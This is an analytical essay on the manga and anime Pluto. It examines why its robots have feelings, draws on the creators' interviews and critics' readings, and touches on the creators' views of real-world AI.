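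After waking, Atom covers his room at the Ministry of Science with the formula for an antiproton bomb, and he neither trusts nor likes himself. Ochanomizu fears that he has become insane or bloodthirsty. Early in the story, Gesicht picked Atom out from a group of schoolchildren because Atom lifted a snail off the pavement and placed it unharmed in a bush. In the eighth volume Atom does the same again, which reassures Ochanomizu that he is "all right now". The anime adds Gesicht's memories to this scene. According to The Review Geek, Atom relives the first steps of Gesicht's adopted child, the child's murder, and Gesicht's question to Haas about how hatred ends. Then he puts the snail down and tells Ochanomizu that he is okay.

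When Atom flies to Thracia to face Pluto, he has strong reasons to kill him. Pluto nearly destroyed Atom and has killed several of his friends, and Atom now remembers how it feels to take revenge. They fight briefly, but Atom makes peace instead of killing him.

Gesicht's chip does not seem to have made this decision for Atom, although Gesicht had also spared Pluto. Atom was gentle with the snail long before he had anyone else's memories, and the chip held both an act of revenge and the regret that followed, so he still had to decide which to follow. The robot Abullah had also woken through hatred, but he set out to wipe out mankind. The comparison is imperfect because the human Abullah died hating and Gesicht did not, but it suggests that an emotion strong enough to start a mind need not control what that mind does next.

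### Hercules and the uses of pain

Hercules, the Greek wrestler who asks Gesicht whether robots are evolving, reached a similar idea without Tenma's help. According to Baba, learning the intent to kill in the war made Hercules less dangerous, because once he recognised that intent in himself, he began to feel sympathy for others. Baba traces the idea to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot". In the play, the robots say that "fear and pain" have changed them into different beings.

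Hercules uses the word "evolving" loosely. Biological evolution happens across generations, whereas he is describing a change within one robot's life, which is closer to growing up. Robots in *Pluto* do have a form of inheritance, though, because one can receive another's memory chip, containing what the other has learned.

Hercules is particularly hard to dismiss as an imitator because, unlike many robots in the story, he is quite comfortable with not being human, as Tropedia notes. His sympathy does not help him pass as human, and it is a handicap in his profession. The war also changed Mont Blanc, who by Hercules's account destroyed more than 3,000 robots in a single battle. TV Tropes records that Mont Blanc broke down in tears when he realised how many lives he had taken.

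Not every robot in *Pluto* has to suffer before it has a mind. Many of the examples involve suffering because the story is a murder mystery about war veterans, and pain also tends to persuade the human characters that robots have minds. But Atom liked butterflies before anyone had fought him or filled him with hatred. Epsilon refused to go to war, and Tropedia reports that he attributes this partly to pacifism and partly to cowardice. He therefore had a conscience and could feel fear without learning either on a battlefield. Uran, who has never been a soldier, senses sadness in others and looks for its source, which leads her from an abandoned kitten to a bullied boy to a confused old man.

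The engineers in the story also seem to have expected robots to have feelings. According to Tropedia, every robot is fitted with a device that dampens its emotions so that the ban on killing holds. If that is right, ordinary robots have emotions from the start, and extreme grief or rage merely overwhelms the damper. Tenma's theory would then apply only to a mind so evenly balanced that it cannot start by itself, and would not explain how a robot butler or policeman came to feel anything.

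Sahad, the robot inside Pluto, is the strongest counterexample. Before he went home to enlist, he studied in the Netherlands, where he bred flowers that might survive in the desert. *Book Review* recounts how he gave each flower a name and told the owner of a flower shop about his dreams. Later, as Pluto, he borrows a spare body, befriends Uran in a Tokyo park and paints flowers for her. Comic Pusher interprets the painting as an abstract picture of memories he can no longer fully recall. Those memories come from before the war, when he already had plans, attachments and a sense of beauty. He did not get these from Abullah's hatred, which kept him from them for most of the rest of his life.

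## What Nagasaki and Urasawa said about why the robots feel

In his widely quoted remarks, Nagasaki doesn't explain why the robots in *Pluto* feel anything, or say whether he agrees with Tenma that it takes hatred to wake a mind. Sahad's story suggests otherwise, since he loved flowers long before he hated anyone. If Nagasaki has explained the robots' feelings in print, the most likely place is a six-page interview about the manga in the Japanese magazine *Tsukuru* in 2007. Urasawa has said more, though mostly about what he felt as a reader of Tezuka.

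### Nagasaki on war

Nagasaki came closest to addressing why the robots feel in the essay that closes the eighth volume, published in June 2009. In a passage quoted by Burnham, Nagasaki recalls that he and Urasawa asked themselves what Tezuka would have focused on if he were still alive, and immediately thought of war. Nagasaki understood Tezuka's point to be that Atom's experience of battle had made him "the first robot in history to understand the meaninglessness of war".

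Nagasaki connects Atom's insight with having been in battle, which suggests that a robot can learn something from fighting that it could not learn from a report. A machine could calculate that a war had done more harm than good without being troubled by it, but Nagasaki seems to take for granted that Atom has experiences, and he does not say where they come from.

Nagasaki's remark suits Tezuka's Atom better than the one in *Pluto*, who has several predecessors, including Epsilon, who refused to go to war, and Mont Blanc, who wept over the robots he had destroyed. Still, Tezuka's title was "The Greatest Robot on Earth", and the last chapter of *Pluto* is called "The Greatest Robot in History". Nagasaki's remark suggests the change could mean that Atom is great because of what he has understood rather than his horsepower.

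He also commented in the same volume that Tezuka had wanted more fighting in *Astro Boy*. The two comments are compatible, because Tezuka could give boys the fights they wanted and still have his hero conclude that the fights were pointless.

Cristoph Mark of the *Daily Yomiuri* interviewed both men for an article of 13 February 2009, two months before the serial ended. He met them separately, Urasawa at home and Nagasaki at his office, so it is clear who said what. Nagasaki's main comment about *Pluto* was an exclamation that he would not do it again. He talked more about *Billy Bat*, the pair's next manga, which is set partly in Japan under American occupation. He said he had wanted to write about the postwar years because today's society had completely forgotten them. Urasawa complained that many young Japanese did not know whom their country had fought in the Second World War.

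Nagasaki and Urasawa were worried about forgetting while they were finishing Pluto, a story about veterans who cannot forget. That worry may be part of what attracted them to robots as witnesses to a war, but this is a guess, because they were discussing another manga when they expressed it.

The article also gives a good reason not to credit Nagasaki with Urasawa's explanations. Nagasaki said he had a feeling that Urasawa wanted *Billy Bat* to tell the story of Walt Disney, but that he himself had no such intention. The two men could write the same manga with different ideas of what it was about, and Nagasaki had to guess at Urasawa's. According to ComiPress' *Naoki Urasawa Talks about Relationship between Mangaka and Editors* (2006), they also seldom saw each other outside work, and Nagasaki thought that artists and editors got on better that way.

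### Nagasaki on imitation and the writer's role

In a 2017 lecture to people who wanted to write manga, Nagasaki said that "creation is an evolution beyond imitation". He was talking about how people make manga. He argued that nobody thinks of a story from scratch, and that a writer who believes he has done so is imitating without knowing it. A reader of *Pluto* could easily mistake the remark for a theory of robot minds, because it also seems to describe Atom, who pretended to enjoy food until he understood what "delicious" meant.

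Urasawa had said something similar in 2005. Keiko Kawamata's *Preliminary Research on Manga Content Development* (2008) quotes his remark that there is nothing original in his generation. Both men had in mind human authors, who can already think and feel when they start copying other people's stories. Their remarks don't help answer whether a robot that copies crying is capable of feeling sad.

Kawamata's case study is more useful on how the two men worked together. For each episode, both men brought a plot to a meeting and argued over it. Urasawa then spent about two days on a storyboard with dialogue and sent it to Nagasaki, who sometimes asked for changes after the inking had begun. Urasawa said in 2007 that when neither would yield, they could look for an alternative that satisfied both. So a scene in *Pluto* may contain an idea that neither man brought to the meeting.

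Nagasaki considers an editor jointly responsible for a manga, but in a 2018 interview he called the artist the lead and the writer a supporting player. He has also said that a good artist can turn a boring script into a hit, and that one who divides the page badly can ruin a good script. Kawamata reports, however, that from *Monster* onwards Nagasaki helped create everything from the characters to the setting.

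### Urasawa on sadness, hatred and messages

Urasawa was born in January 1960, so he was four when Tezuka's story began and had just turned five when it ended. He has recalled feeling sad when he read it and described it as a story about the emptiness of hatred and war. He told Mark that it "wasn't about a righteous robot that took down bad robots". Reading it had felt like being told something very deep, meant for adults.

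Tezuka's sultan sends Pluto out to kill more from vanity than from hatred. In *Pluto*, the war leaves Abullah with a hatred that outlives him, and the robot who inherits it starts the killing again in peacetime.

When Urasawa reread Tezuka's story as an adult, some scenes were missing or different from what he remembered, and he realised that he had imagined more of the story than Tezuka had drawn. Some of the sorrow he found in Tezuka was therefore probably his own. The sympathy he felt for the robots as a small boy, and what he imagined about them, may explain more about the robots of *Pluto* than any theory of artificial minds would. Forty years later, he had the chance to draw his own version.

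Urasawa thinks Tezuka's story was already dark. In 2019 he told Crunchyroll that adaptations had made *Astro Boy* seem wholesome and safe, and that anyone who adapted Tezuka properly would end up with a very dark story. Popverse's *Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy is much darker* likewise reports that he regards *Pluto* as faithful to the original's dark undertones. He is right that Tezuka's robots suffer and die, but the same events feel heavier in *Pluto* because it leaves out Tezuka's slapstick.

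Urasawa had also been interested in robots with feelings for a long time. Kawamata notes that *Return*, the story that won him a newcomers' prize in 1982, is about the friendship between a boy and a killer robot fit for the scrapheap. Nagasaki did not become his editor until his first professional work, in 1983. Urasawa could therefore have thought of a gentle war machine like Sahad on his own, although this does not prove that he did. In 2006 he joked that he proposed outrageous things at story meetings and regretted them at the storyboard stage, because he couldn't draw robots.

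Urasawa's account of his working method suggests caution about reading Tenma's speeches on hatred as the author's own opinion. In a 2006 interview that Kawamata quotes, he said that the characters move the story forward and that he would never make up a story to deliver a message. While drawing *Monster*, a thriller about a surgeon and a serial killer, he held imaginary interviews with the characters about their thoughts, their lives and what they would do next. The killer, Johan, exhausted Urasawa because he could not understand Johan however often he asked.

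If Urasawa worked on *Pluto* in the same way, he had a practical reason to give his robots feelings. A robot that wanted nothing would have given him no way to move the plot forward. Tenma's theory would then be something a bitter man who had lost his son might well believe, and Urasawa need not believe it himself.

This seems to conflict with Nagasaki's memory that he and Urasawa settled on war as Tezuka's theme. But writers can choose a subject without deciding in advance what their characters will conclude about it. Urasawa may also have been describing an ideal, as artists often do in interviews.

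His remarks about himself are closer to Tenma. According to Kawamata, he traced his creative drive to a wish for revenge against the hostility he sensed around him as a child. When he was five, his separated parents reunited, and his mother would go out to work and leave him in what felt like a stranger's house. He was frightened there, and says he still asks before taking food from his own refrigerator. Yet he wanted the darkness he drew to lead somewhere and to be something everybody could accept in the end, and he insisted on a sound moral basis. Gesicht's last conviction, that nothing comes of hatred, is much closer to that aim than Tenma's praise of hatred.

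### Urasawa and Maruyama on real AI

Netflix released the anime of *Pluto* on 26 October 2023, in eight episodes of about an hour each. By then AI programs that could write and draw were in wide use, and interviewers asked about them. In remarks published that year by the Japanese news site Gigazine, Urasawa said he had disliked AI at first, then was alarmed to catch himself admiring a line in an AI-generated picture. He also said AI was advancing so fast that the drama of *Pluto* no longer seemed so far-fetched.

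Urasawa, like North No. 2's employer Paul Duncan, had spent his life on an art and did not expect a machine to be good at it. But he was admiring a line, and a line can be beautiful even if nobody felt anything while drawing it. A picture generator also has nothing like North's nightmares. Urasawa's remarks show that he took AI seriously as a rival at drawing, but not that he thought it could suffer.

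The anime's producer, Masao Maruyama, co-founded the studios Madhouse and MAPPA and had worked with Tezuka. He told Kotaku at Anime Expo in 2023 that *Astro Boy* was about a robot, whereas the new series was about the coexistence of humans and robots. He added that the times had finally caught up with Tezuka and Urasawa. He considered AI convenient if people used it wisely, but sensed a danger that it might come to dominate them.

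Maruyama's contrast is a little unfair to Tezuka, who was already writing about robots' rights. The fear of domination fits Dr. Roosevelt and the robot Abullah, but not most of the other robots. Humans send the great robots to war, own the company records and decide which memories the detective Gesicht may keep. Viewers who take the anime as a warning about AI taking over would have to overlook much of what happens to him.

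### Workers, mirrors and casualties of war

Baba places *Pluto* in a tradition, going back to *R.U.R.*, of stories in which robots meant to be convenient tools rebel. The manga gives more support to The Conversation's view of the robots as an exploited class, because they are exploited more often than they rebel. Most of the seven great robots did what their governments asked, and several regretted it. Exploitation explains why humans find it convenient to ignore a robot's feelings, but not why the robot has them.

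For Park, the robots raise questions about what a human being is and how anyone could know. Readers can see themselves in Gesicht, but if the robots are used as a mirror, their suffering matters only for what humans can learn about themselves from it. In the story, Helena's grief is a misfortune for her, and this reading would treat it as a lesson for the reader.

In the manga, robots can check each other's feelings more directly than humans can. Burnham explains that a robot's memory chip records its thoughts and feelings as well as what it sees and hears. A second robot who inserts the chip relives an event just as the first experienced it.

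One objection to the test is that humans cannot take it, so they have to rely on the report of another robot, whose feelings they also doubt. A weaker objection is that the test might show that the second robot feels something when it runs the recording, even if the first had only stored data. But the two robots have similar minds, and it would be odd if the sorrow appeared only on the second run.

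Burnham's own reading is that the 39th Central Asian War has warped everyone exposed to it, winners as well as losers, and that loss affects robots as it does humans. Of the critics' readings, this one is best supported by what Nagasaki and Urasawa have said, since both named war as the heart of Tezuka's story. Burnham is less convincing when he suggests that the robots keep painful memories to understand human emotions. Helena keeps hers because they are memories of her husband, and Europol gave Gesicht no choice.

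In 2018, Michael Billington, then The Guardian's theatre critic, reviewed the London run of a stage version of Pluto directed by Sidi Larbi Cherkaoui, which had opened in Tokyo in 2015. He gave it three stars out of five. He found the visuals spectacular and the plea for a world without hatred admirable, but the show did not move him. He also complained that it never explained how humans and robots could usefully coexist.

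The complaint is only half fair as a criticism of the manga. Over eight volumes, Urasawa and Nagasaki have room to show how particular humans and robots come to terms, as Duncan does with North and Haas with Gesicht. In both cases someone pays attention to what another person has lost, which is at least the start of an explanation.

Billington's case is stronger when it concerns institutions. The International Robot Laws are already in force when the story opens, and nobody proposes a reform that would make them effective. The manga ends with Pluto's sacrifice and leaves open who would stop a police force from editing its officers' memories. But "usefully" is an awkward word for what is missing, since Europol wronged Gesicht because he was useful.
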